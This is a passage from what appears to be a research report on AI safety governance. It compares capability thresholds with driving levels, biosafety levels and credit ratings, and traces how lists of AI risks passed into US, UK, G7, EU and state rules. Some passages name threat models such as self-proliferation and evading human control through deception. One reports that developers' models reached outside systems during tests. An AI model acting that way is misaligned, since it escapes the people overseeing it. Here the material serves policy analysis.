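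SAE never offered the levels as a safety standard. It calls them "descriptive and informative rather than normative" and warns readers not to conclude that a feature is unsafe because it does not meet a level's definition. But one of J3016's stated purposes is to help settle the scope of laws, so legislators who used it that way were not misusing it.

SAE says that a driving automation level expresses what the manufacturer designed a feature to do. No one measures the level, and SAE says that no complete set of tests could establish it. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even if it meets a road it cannot handle. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, describes a stated level as the developer's promise to the public. AI capability thresholds are more demanding in this respect because they at least refer to what a model can do.

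SAE says its levels are not a ranking. A Level 4 airport shuttle on a fenced track can be fairly easy to build, while a Level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is much harder. The levels describe who does the driving but not how difficult the surroundings are. People still read Level 4 as better than Level 3, and some suppliers now advertise "Level 2+" systems, although SAE rules out levels in between. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing the numbers with names such as "assisted driving" and describing a system's abilities separately from the driver's duties.

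### How one company used Level 2

California has special rules for companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads. Tesla sold a feature called Full Self-Driving and let customers try a beta version on city streets. Jalopnik's *Tesla Confirms To California DMV That The Full Self-Driving Beta Will Never Be Full Self-Driving* quotes a letter in which Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that the feature kept the car at "SAE Level 2 capability" and did not make it autonomous under the department's rules.

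That number affected what Tesla had to disclose. If California had counted the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to report every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, and the state would have published the reports, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2021), Smith argued that Tesla was plainly testing an automated driving system and should follow the same rules as every other company testing one. The California DMV said the next month that it was reconsidering its approach.

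SAE's text partly supports Smith, since a feature that a manufacturer designs for Level 4 remains Level 4 during testing, even when a human supervises it. But this depends on the manufacturer's intent, and Tesla had said Level 2. Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, calls this the "Level 2 loophole" in *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021). He accuses the industry of promoting J3016 as a basis for safety regulation despite knowing that it is not a safety standard. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust* (2022), Widen and Koopman propose that the law instead distinguish test vehicles from finished products.

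The case is good evidence that a category can change which duties a company faces. The effect depended on California as well as SAE, because the state had tied the duty to report crashes to a category, and the company could say which category it was in. In a separate case, California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* announced the department's later ruling that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. That ruling concerned Tesla's marketing, not the SAE levels.

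### What drivers make of the levels

In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues surveyed 292 drivers in July 2018. They described a type of automation and asked which of four jobs the driver would still have to do: braking and accelerating, steering, watching the road, and responding in an emergency. The average score was 2.77 out of 4, where random guessing would average 2. People did best at the two ends of the scale. The researchers also tested simpler terms of their own, which did better than SAE's for two of the six types of automation, worse for two and about the same for the other two. The number of distinctions may therefore confuse people more than SAE's wording does. The respondents were in their early sixties on average and found the survey through notices on university websites, so they may not be typical drivers.

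In a larger quiz, by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the research firm J.D. Power, most of the 4,000 car owners thought that driver assistance made a car "fully automated" and self-driving, according to Streetsblog USA's *Most Drivers Don't Know the Difference Between AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021). A reply, Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), pointed out that SAE tells people not to use "self-driving" because it has no fixed meaning. Some of the wrong answers may have been reasonable answers to a vague question.

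Better evidence comes from people who use these systems regularly. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 users of each of three Level 2 systems. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that 53% of the surveyed Cadillac Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, as were 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. All three systems are Level 2, so the level cannot explain the gap of 41 percentage points between Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist. Differences in the systems' design, marketing and buyers are more likely causes.

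Many drivers may never see the SAE levels in official material. Kim and colleagues checked the owner's manuals for several Level 2 systems and found that they used brand names instead. People do hear about the levels from news stories, advertisements and salespeople.

For *Levels of What?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2021) put 20 people in a car that seemed to drive itself around the San Francisco Bay area. A hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car, imitating a Level 2 system and a Level 4 one. When the participants described the two modes afterwards, about half of what they said concerned the driver: how much attention the mode required, who was in control and what they had to operate. They also talked about traffic and types of road, which a level number doesn't cover.

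Some critics think the levels have affected the direction of the technology. Hopkins and Schwanen's *Talking about automated vehicles* (2021) argues that the levels help shape what they describe, in both intended and unintended ways, and that they reflect the outlook of technical experts. Other critics say that a scale ending in "full automation" makes full automation look like the obvious goal and leaves out ways for people and machines to share the work. This is plausible, but companies were pursuing driverless cars before the levels were published in 2014.

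A 2023 workshop that Kim and colleagues held with seven experts from research, industry and government suggests that the levels have a more modest influence. According to the experts, carmakers use the levels in early discussions about a new model and then switch to listing particular features. Policymakers do much the same when they begin drafting rules. Seven people cannot represent a whole industry, but if they are right, a level scheme has most influence while people are deciding what to discuss, and searching only the final rules for its wording would miss much of that influence.

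### Biosafety levels

A biosafety level describes a laboratory and how people work in it. Students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench at Level 1. Level 3 is for microbes that can spread through the air and cause serious disease, such as tuberculosis bacteria. It requires controlled airflow and two sets of self-closing doors. At Level 4, scientists who study Ebola wear suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into sealed cabinets. A separate scale of "risk groups" grades the microbes themselves.

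Evidence that laboratory workers were catching infections came before biosafety levels. Around 1950 the microbiologists Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike sent questionnaires to about 5,000 American laboratories and collected 1,342 cases of infections caught at work. By 1976 Pike's count had reached 3,921. Fewer than a fifth followed a known accident, which suggested that workers were breathing in microbes without noticing and gave designers a reason to control the air. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) published four levels of containment for genetic engineering in 1976. In 1984 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) set out today's four biosafety levels in a handbook, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*.

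The handbook is officially advice, but other rules give it force. NIH makes compliance with its genetic engineering guidelines a condition of funding, and federal regulations tell laboratories with especially dangerous microbes to consult the handbook when they write their safety plans. The scientist in charge assesses the risks and proposes a level. For genetic engineering, a committee at the institution with at least two outside members must review the choice. The AI developers that borrowed the idea of biosafety levels mostly leave the equivalent decision to their own executives.

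A correct biosafety level does not protect people if staff are wrong about what a sample contains. In 2004 researchers at an institute in Beijing caught SARS, and the mother of one of them died of it. Investigators suspected that staff had taken the virus out of high containment because they wrongly believed they had inactivated it. Ten years later CDC staff made the same kind of mistake with anthrax and sent possibly live bacteria to laboratories that were not equipped for them. Dozens of people may have been exposed, though none fell ill. In both cases officials already knew the microbe was dangerous.

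### Credit ratings

John Moody began selling grades of American railway bonds to investors in 1909. A grade is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, and at first it had no legal effect. In 1936 the federal bank regulator told banks not to buy bonds classed as speculative in the rating manuals. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good grades from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". It did not define the phrase, but it accepted Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch as qualifying. Other regulators then used the phrase in rules for insurers, banks and investment funds. By this time the agencies were charging the borrowers whose bonds they rated, which gave them a reason to give good grades.

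*Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010), by Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan, separates the effect of writing ratings into rules from the effect of the information they give investors. A fourth agency, DBRS, was already rating American companies when the commission recognised it in 2003. Recognition made its ratings count under the rules without making them any better informed. Borrowing costs then fell by about 0.39 percentage points for companies that DBRS rated one notch higher than the other agencies did. A company with $1 billion of debt would eventually save $3.9 million a year. Neither driving nor biosafety offers such clear evidence that putting a private grade into a rule adds to the grade's influence.

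The grades failed badly on securities made from home loans. According to the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's gave its top grade to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of them. Investors and regulators had relied on the same grades, so the errors hurt many institutions at once.

In section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and write their own standards instead. The agencies took years to do this. Bank regulators now count a bond as "investment grade" if the borrower has adequate capacity to repay. Each bank must judge that for itself, though it may still consult ratings. The three big rating agencies kept more than 90% of the market, and many private contracts and investment funds continued to use their ratings.

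The best evidence on what happens when a rule drops ratings comes from a slightly earlier reform. In 2009 state insurance regulators stopped using ratings to decide how much capital insurers needed for mortgage securities, and hired an outside firm to estimate the losses. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found in *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (2022) that insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, and bought more of the risky new ones. The new method had removed the capital cushion against unexpected losses. The regulators had replaced one weakness with another, so the case mostly shows the importance of what replaces ratings.

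Another study, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), by Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang, found that the agencies gave companies lower grades and issued more false warnings after the act. But the act also made it easier to sue the agencies, and the three economists attribute the change to the agencies protecting themselves, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of removing ratings from the rules.

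### How far the comparison reaches

| | Driving levels | Biosafety levels | Credit ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | An engineers' association, building on a German government scheme | US public health agencies | Private companies |
| Legal force | None alone; some state rules depend on the levels | Advice, backed by funding conditions and rules on dangerous microbes | Built into many federal rules until after 2010 |
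| Who assigns the grade | The manufacturer | The laboratory, often with a review committee | An agency that the borrower usually pays |
| How errors came to light | A dispute over reporting duties; surveys of drivers | Infections and accidents | Downgrades and losses in a financial crisis |

AI safety frameworks combine features of the level schemes in driving, biosafety and finance. They attach safeguards to a grade, as biosafety levels do. As in driving, the company that makes the product assigns the grade. It loses money if the grade is too high, much as a bond issuer does if its rating is too low, but bond issuers had to persuade another firm to give them a better rating. An AI developer can also rewrite its own scale, whereas a carmaker has to convince a committee to change the definition of Level 3.

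The comparison is weakest on measurement. Pike could count infected laboratory workers, and a frozen virus changes little in ten years. Investigators can compare crashes per mile, although the SAE level does not measure them. A general AI model may be only a few months old when its developer has to grade it, and it can become more capable when users connect it to new tools. The gravest harms on the developers' lists have never happened, so nobody can check a threshold against past cases. Cyberattack is a partial exception, because a tester can see whether a model has broken into a browser.

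Mortgage security ratings come closest to this position among the older schemes. The rating agencies had decades of records on companies that failed to repay, but many of the mortgage products were new, and the agencies gave too little weight to the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. Because the agencies made the same mistake, a second agency's triple-A rating was much weaker confirmation than it seemed.

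## Developers' risk categories in laws and commitments

Between May 2023 and September 2026, researchers, companies and governments produced at least ten documents that list the gravest dangers of advanced AI, and many of the lists are similar. A tenth list that includes cyberattacks adds little evidence that they are among the gravest dangers if its drafters had read the other nine. Small details of wording show that some drafters did copy earlier lists, and also show where governments departed from them.

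### Two papers from 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early version of the list in May 2023, four months before Anthropic published its first safety framework. It named nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (for example, a model knowing whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (a model breaking out and running copies of itself elsewhere). The paper counted a risk as extreme if it could cost tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or could badly disrupt the social and political order.

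The list left out structural risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with politics and the economy, because testing a model reveals less about them. What researchers could measure therefore affected the list from the start, much as it later affected OpenAI's choice of Tracked Categories.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) argued that governments would have to regulate the most capable models. It gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: letting a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, spreading persuasive and personally tailored disinformation, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control. For the weapons example, it cited an experiment in which researchers asked a drug-discovery system for toxic molecules and received more than 40,000 candidates. That system was a narrow scientific tool, so some of the concern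 came from laboratory evidence that did not involve developers' general-purpose models.

The authors came from these employers:

| Employer | *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | *Frontier AI Regulation* |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Shevlane, Farquhar, Phuong, Marchal, Ho, Hawkins, Kim, Gabriel, Bolina, Dafoe | Barnhart, Ho |
| OpenAI | Leung, Kokotajlo | Leung, O'Keefe, Brundage, Hadfield (also University of Toronto) |
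| Other developers | Clark (Anthropic) | Horvitz (Microsoft), Hooker (Cohere For AI) |
| Policy and research institutes | Garfinkel and Anderljung (GovAI), Whittlestone (Centre for Long-Term Resilience), Christiano (Alignment Research Center) | Anderljung and Schuett (GovAI), Whittlestone (Centre for Long-Term Resilience), Fist (Center for a New American Security), Cass-Beggs (Centre for International Governance Innovation), Chang (Andrew W. Marshall Foundation), Siddarth (Collective Intelligence Project) |
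| Universities | Kolt (Toronto), Siddarth (Oxford), Avin (Cambridge), Bengio (Montréal) | Korinek (Virginia), Avin (Cambridge), Bullock (Washington), Collins and Shavit (Harvard), Kolt (Toronto), Trager (UCLA) |
| Law firm | None | Hayes, Wolf (Akin Gump) |

The May paper had 21 authors, 13 of whom worked for developers. The July paper had 24 authors, eight of whom listed a developer among their employers, and Shavit did the work while a contractor for OpenAI. Developers' staff clearly helped to write these early lists, but so did academics and policy researchers. Seven people signed both papers, so the two are not independent of each other.

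### From company promises to European law

Later in July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The privacy group EPIC lists the seven companies in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), asked the companies to pay significant attention to five risks when testing new models: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattack; models that use tools or control physical systems; models that "self-replicate"; and societal risks such as bias. This list omits persuasion, which was in both papers, and adds bias.

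The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) on 27 October, a few days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Its list of risks includes manipulation again. Its entry on weapons covers "developing, designing, acquiring, or using" them, where the July commitments have "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The four actions are in the same order, and both texts leave out nuclear weapons, which a person writing from scratch about weapons of mass destruction would probably have included. In this case the link is documented, because the British paper credits six of its nine processes to the July commitments.

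The first of the nine processes, "responsible capability scaling", closely resembles the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that Anthropic had published the month before. A company sets thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if it reaches a threshold without them. The UK government's announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), described this as something several companies were already doing. The government said it was not recommending any particular combination of processes, but it had asked leading companies to describe their policies under nine headings, including this one. A company without such a policy therefore had to answer under a heading that had probably come from a competitor.

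British officials developed the idea too. They wanted thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them, though they doubted that testing was good enough yet. They also suggested lower "buffer thresholds" that a model would reach before the serious ones. Google DeepMind, which cites British guidance in its framework, now sets its alert thresholds in much the same way. The British government may have influenced DeepMind, but the officials had gathered their ideas partly from companies, so a developer may have thought of the approach first.

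Three days after the British paper, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by three examples of dangerous abilities, one of which is "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. This wording seems to combine two earlier texts. The July commitments refer to "lower barriers to entry" and "acquisition, or use", and Anderljung and colleagues describe a "non-expert" who can "design and synthesize" a weapon.

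The wording on loss of control is even closer. *Frontier AI Regulation* has "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order has "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". It is very unlikely that two groups came up with that phrase independently. Which text influenced the other is less certain, because the paper's current version dates from 7 November, eight days after the order. The paper could have influenced the order only if the July version already had the phrase. Disinformation, the paper's other example, is not among the order's three.

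The G7 group of wealthy democracies published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct on the same day as Biden's order. The code repeats most of the July commitments' list, with the comma missing from "design, acquisition". It adds nuclear weapons, models that train other models, interference with critical infrastructure, disinformation, and the risk that one event sets off a "chain reaction" affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

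Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, follows the G7 list almost word for word, including the same missing comma and the odd phrase "an entire domain activity". The recital, which explains the law's aims but creates no duties, credits the list to "international approaches". The drafters added a phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which matches the declaration that governments agreed at the Bletchley summit. They also left out a reminder, found in both the July commitments and the G7 code, that cyber capabilities can help defenders.

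A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared correct phrase, because two officials worried about the same weapons might independently write "development, design, acquisition" but are unlikely to drop the same comma. So European drafters almost certainly worked from the G7 text, whose drafters had worked from the White House text.

This is limited evidence of the companies' influence. Seven companies agreed to the original list and the White House published it, but the wording doesn't show whether a company or an official proposed "self-replicate", or what the AI Act would have contained without the list. Perhaps European drafters needed examples for a recital and took the most convenient international ones. In MacKenzie's terms, the July list was performative at least in the generic sense, because other people used it. Showing that it was also effective would require evidence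 of how the negotiators made their decisions.

### Shorter lists in later rules

The AI Act sets broad duties for the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, finished in 2025, explains how companies can meet them. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, describes two tiers of risk in the code. Signatories must look for a wide range of possible risks, including threats to public health, fundamental rights and democratic processes. Four risks need particular attention: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies must always assess these four.

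The European code's four risk categories match the examples in *Frontier AI Regulation* one for one, though the wording differs. This is weak evidence of copying, since experts could easily arrive at such broad categories separately. The code's drafters also departed from OpenAI's safety framework, including manipulation even though OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework earlier in 2025.

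Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

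Very little of this wording comes from the developers' current frameworks. California's threshold for harm is far lower than OpenAI's, which starts at thousands of victims. Anthropic and OpenAI set their lower weapons thresholds by whether a model helps people with basic training, while California's depends on how good the help is. OpenAI restricted Astra partly because hackers might misuse it, but SB 53's clause on cyberattacks covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, so it appears to leave out attacks that a person directs with a model's help.

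California's list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) has no counterpart in the earlier lists, and the current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no threshold for it. Shevlane and colleagues came closest when they suggested that a self-proliferating model might earn money through ransomware, a form of extortion. The clause's test is whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it. That test comes from criminal law, which makes the list the clearest example of a category that legislators did not take from developers.

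Developers can supply evidence for a law even when they don't supply its risk categories. A press release from the bill's author, published by the California State Senate, quotes an expert report that cites the companies' "own reporting" of "concerning capability jumps".

METR's comparison of the laws shows that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover the same risks as California's SB 53. All three include autonomous theft because they share one list, so they are not three independent decisions to treat it as a risk.

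Laws have also left out AI that speeds up AI research, for which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds. Shevlane and colleagues listed "AI development" in May 2023, but it is not among the European code's four risks or in SB 53's definition. The closest entry in the governments' 2023 lists is the G7's phrase about "training other models". Lawmakers may have had a good reason to omit the category, since their lists mostly describe harms and faster research harms nobody by itself. Still, the omission is evidence that they did not simply adopt the companies' lists.

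The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the shortest list of risks. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies should monitor their models for risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The accord calls for four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. It creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding".

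The accord's biological, chemical and cyber risks match two of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories and leave out the nuclear and radiological weapons that most of the recent lists include. This is consistent with the companies having influenced the text, which would be natural because they had to sign it. The sentence about unintended hacking suggests a different cause. Mascellino connects it with recent disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The common-cause explanation predicts this kind of addition after an alarming event, although here the companies' own models caused the event.

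The table compares all ten texts. For Executive Order 14110, it covers only the definition of a dual-use foundation model, because the rest of the order also deals with discrimination, privacy and jobs. The entries for the accord are based on press reports.

| Text | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Persuasion or disinformation | Bias and rights | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Weapons acquisition | Yes | Self-proliferation, situational awareness, deception | Persuasion, political strategy | No | AI development, long-horizon planning |
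| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Biological, chemical | Yes | Evading human control | Tailored disinformation | No | None |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biological, chemical, radiological | Yes | Self-replication | No | Bias | Tool use, physical systems |
| UK government, October 2023 | Biological, chemical, radiological | Yes | Controllability, including self-replication | Deception and manipulation | Bias | Security of the AI system |
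| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Evading human control or oversight | No | No | None |
| Hiroshima Process code, October 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Self-replication, training other models | Disinformation | Bias, privacy, democratic values | Physical systems, critical infrastructure, chain reactions |
| Recital 110, 2024 | CBRN | Yes | As in the G7 code, plus "issues of control" | Disinformation | Bias, privacy, democratic values | As in the G7 code |
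| EU Code of Practice, 2025 (four main risks) | CBRN | Yes | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Only in the broader tier | Broader tier of other risks |
| SB 53, September 2025 | CBRN | Only if autonomous | Evading developer or user | No | No | Autonomous murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Biological, chemical | Yes | Unintended hacking | No | No | None |

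Weapons, cyberattack and some form of loss of control appear in all ten texts. Since 2023, bias has moved from the main list of risks to a minor place, which brings the rules closer to the developers' frameworks. But this may be partly because other laws already cover discrimination, and Anderljung and colleagues had proposed rules for extreme risks to supplement such laws.

### "Frontier" and "super intelligence"

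Most of these texts also use the word "frontier", but define it differently. Shevlane and colleagues "loosely" defined the frontier as models that roughly match or exceed the best existing ones and differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Anderljung and colleagues defined what they termed "frontier AI" by danger, as highly capable models that *could* have abilities that severely threaten public safety. They admitted that this definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

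The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". They listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and others as examples of that frontier, so GPT-4 itself was outside their scope. Three months later, British officials chose a definition of "frontier AI" that did not mention danger and included models that only "match" the most advanced ones (UK Government Office for Science, 2023). The Bletchley summit then gave the term diplomatic standing. In a statement to Parliament, the UK government described the summit's declaration as "an initial, mutual understanding of frontier AI".

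Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act used terms other than "frontier". California returned to the word with SB 1047, which would have created a "Frontier Model Division", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which METR describes as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Biden's order had imposed duties at the same threshold, while the EU uses 10<sup>25</sup>. Because such a cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, the match suggests that California borrowed from the federal order.

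In June 2026 the Trump administration gave "frontier" another meaning. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which systems are "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the decision depends on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. Participation is voluntary, and developers who take part give the government up to 30 days to examine a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners.

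Within about three years, "frontier" had come to refer to a model's danger, its rank among other models, the computing power behind it, and its score on a secret test of hacking ability. Researchers, many of them at AI companies, helped popularise the word, but officials later decided whom it covered. Like "CBRN", it is a boundary object, a term that different groups can use without agreeing on what it means.

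Gina Helfrich, who works on the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The harms of terminology* (2024) that people should reject the term "frontier AI", partly because of its associations with colonial conquest. Her objection applies however the term is defined. The British definition has a more practical weakness, because it compares models only with one another. A model that could help to make a pathogen would stop being "frontier" once more capable models appeared, even though it would be just as dangerous.

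A government can also rename the whole field. On the day he signed the accord, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's official name for AI, and he asked Congress to pass a law doing the same, Basu reports. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. Google DeepMind's highest level, for example, is for general systems that outperform everyone, and in 2023 the company thought none existed. Under the president's usage, the term could cover both Astra and a simple program that sorts an agency's mail.

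No developer's scheme uses the term this way, so the order's category is an official one that did not come from the companies. Company executives even followed the president's usage by signing a document with "Super Intelligence" in its title. But the text still refers to "frontier models", perhaps because a term that covers every AI system cannot distinguish the ones that need four layers of checks. The new name will be performative only in the generic sense if agencies use it without changing any decisions.

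### A broader comparison from 2024

All ten texts concentrate on the most capable models. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, which predates the European code and SB 53, makes a broader comparison of eight government policies (Biden's executive order, two from the EU and five from China) and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read every line without help from language models and merged entries that meant much the same, which left 314 types of risk. For example, they grouped OpenAI's rule against giving tailored legal or medical advice without a professional's review with Google's rule against practising law or medicine without a licence.

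The companies' combined list of risk categories was broader than the governments'. The EU, the United States and China shared few categories. The researchers count seven shared categories but name ten, including privacy violations, discrimination and automated decision-making. The ten don't include weapons or cyberattacks. No company policy included harm to workers' rights and jobs, which was one of the American categories.

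These results are a useful baseline, but they do not show that companies were ahead of governments, because a combined list from 16 documents will tend to be longer than one from eight. The total of 314 also depends heavily on how the researchers counted. They paired each kind of privacy violation with each kind of personal data, which gave 72 types, and did something similar for discrimination, which gave 60. Together these make up 42% of the total.

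*AIR 2024* leaves out safety frameworks, which is a more serious limitation for tracing the influence of developers' capability thresholds. It covers acceptable-use policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. A company may ban harassment in such a policy without treating it as a reason to delay a release. *AIR 2024* and the ten texts on advanced AI therefore compare different parts of what companies publish.

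*AIR 2024* provides its clearest evidence of influence in the case of China. DeepSeek and Baidu were the two companies in its sample that officially offered services in mainland China, and their policies covered more than 90% of the risk categories in the country's 2023 rules for generative AI. They were also the only companies in the sample to prohibit "disrupting social order", a category that includes subverting state authority. Chinese regulators had written rules on similar concerns before generative AI became popular, so the companies almost certainly took the category from the government.

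## Who brought the categories into policy

A dropped comma can show that one government copied another's list, but not who first suggested the items or why officials accepted them. Interviews, hearings, public comments and successive drafts are better evidence of both, and they also help test the charge that AI companies have captured their regulators. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By that definition, a developer could get its own threshold written into law without regulatory capture, as long as the threshold served the public interest.

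### An idea from outside the companies

The idea of tying safeguards to a model's abilities came partly from outside the companies. ARC Evals, the nonprofit team that later became METR, developed the concept of a "responsible scaling policy" and advised Anthropic. When Anthropic announced its policy in September 2023, it credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework that inspired its approach. A week later ARC Evals published its own explanation and urged other developers to adopt such policies.

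Academics also had a part in this. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montréal co-wrote the May 2023 paper with Shevlane and colleagues, as did Paul Christiano, who then ran ARC Evals' parent organisation.

Capability thresholds came partly from people outside the AI developers, but these outsiders had ties to the companies. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and ARC Evals could test unreleased models only when their makers allowed it. The companies also wrote the first working policies based on the idea, which officials could then read and cite.

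### How companies reach policymakers

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13.

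Several interviewees worried about the companies' self-governance. Wei and colleagues give Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the White House commitments as examples. A think-tank executive said that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it then has little more to spend while its competitors have to catch up.

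This testimony is useful because it comes from people who watched the process and concerns one of the documents at issue. But the table prompted the answers, and the developers' staff had no chance to reply. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time. They mainly feared that industry would get weak rules or none, which is a different worry from industry choosing the list of dangers.

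Some of this agenda-setting took place in public hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, grouping statements into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. Senators took up all three themes. The paper counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, though elsewhere it gives the number of witnesses as 21.

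Senators sometimes left out the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the first hearing that the company hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses". Another of Leach's examples is weaker. An NVIDIA executive told the third hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first, so he could not have taken it from the executive's testimony.

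Leach's study is better evidence about the assumptions behind a debate than about the contents of any rule, because it does not examine capability thresholds or lists of dangers. A senator who thinks AI is unstoppable will probably prefer managing its risks to pausing it, and developers' frameworks are a ready way to do that, but this last step is an inference.

Written comments to federal agencies leave a larger record. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,664 comments of at least two pages on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles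 at about eight times the rate of businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies control what regulators know. That seems right, but citations are a poor measure of a developer's advantage, because a developer knows how its unreleased models behave and can describe this without citing anything. The study also doesn't measure what regulators did with the comments. It mentions earlier research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Even an official reply to a company's comment would therefore be weak evidence that the company changed the rule.

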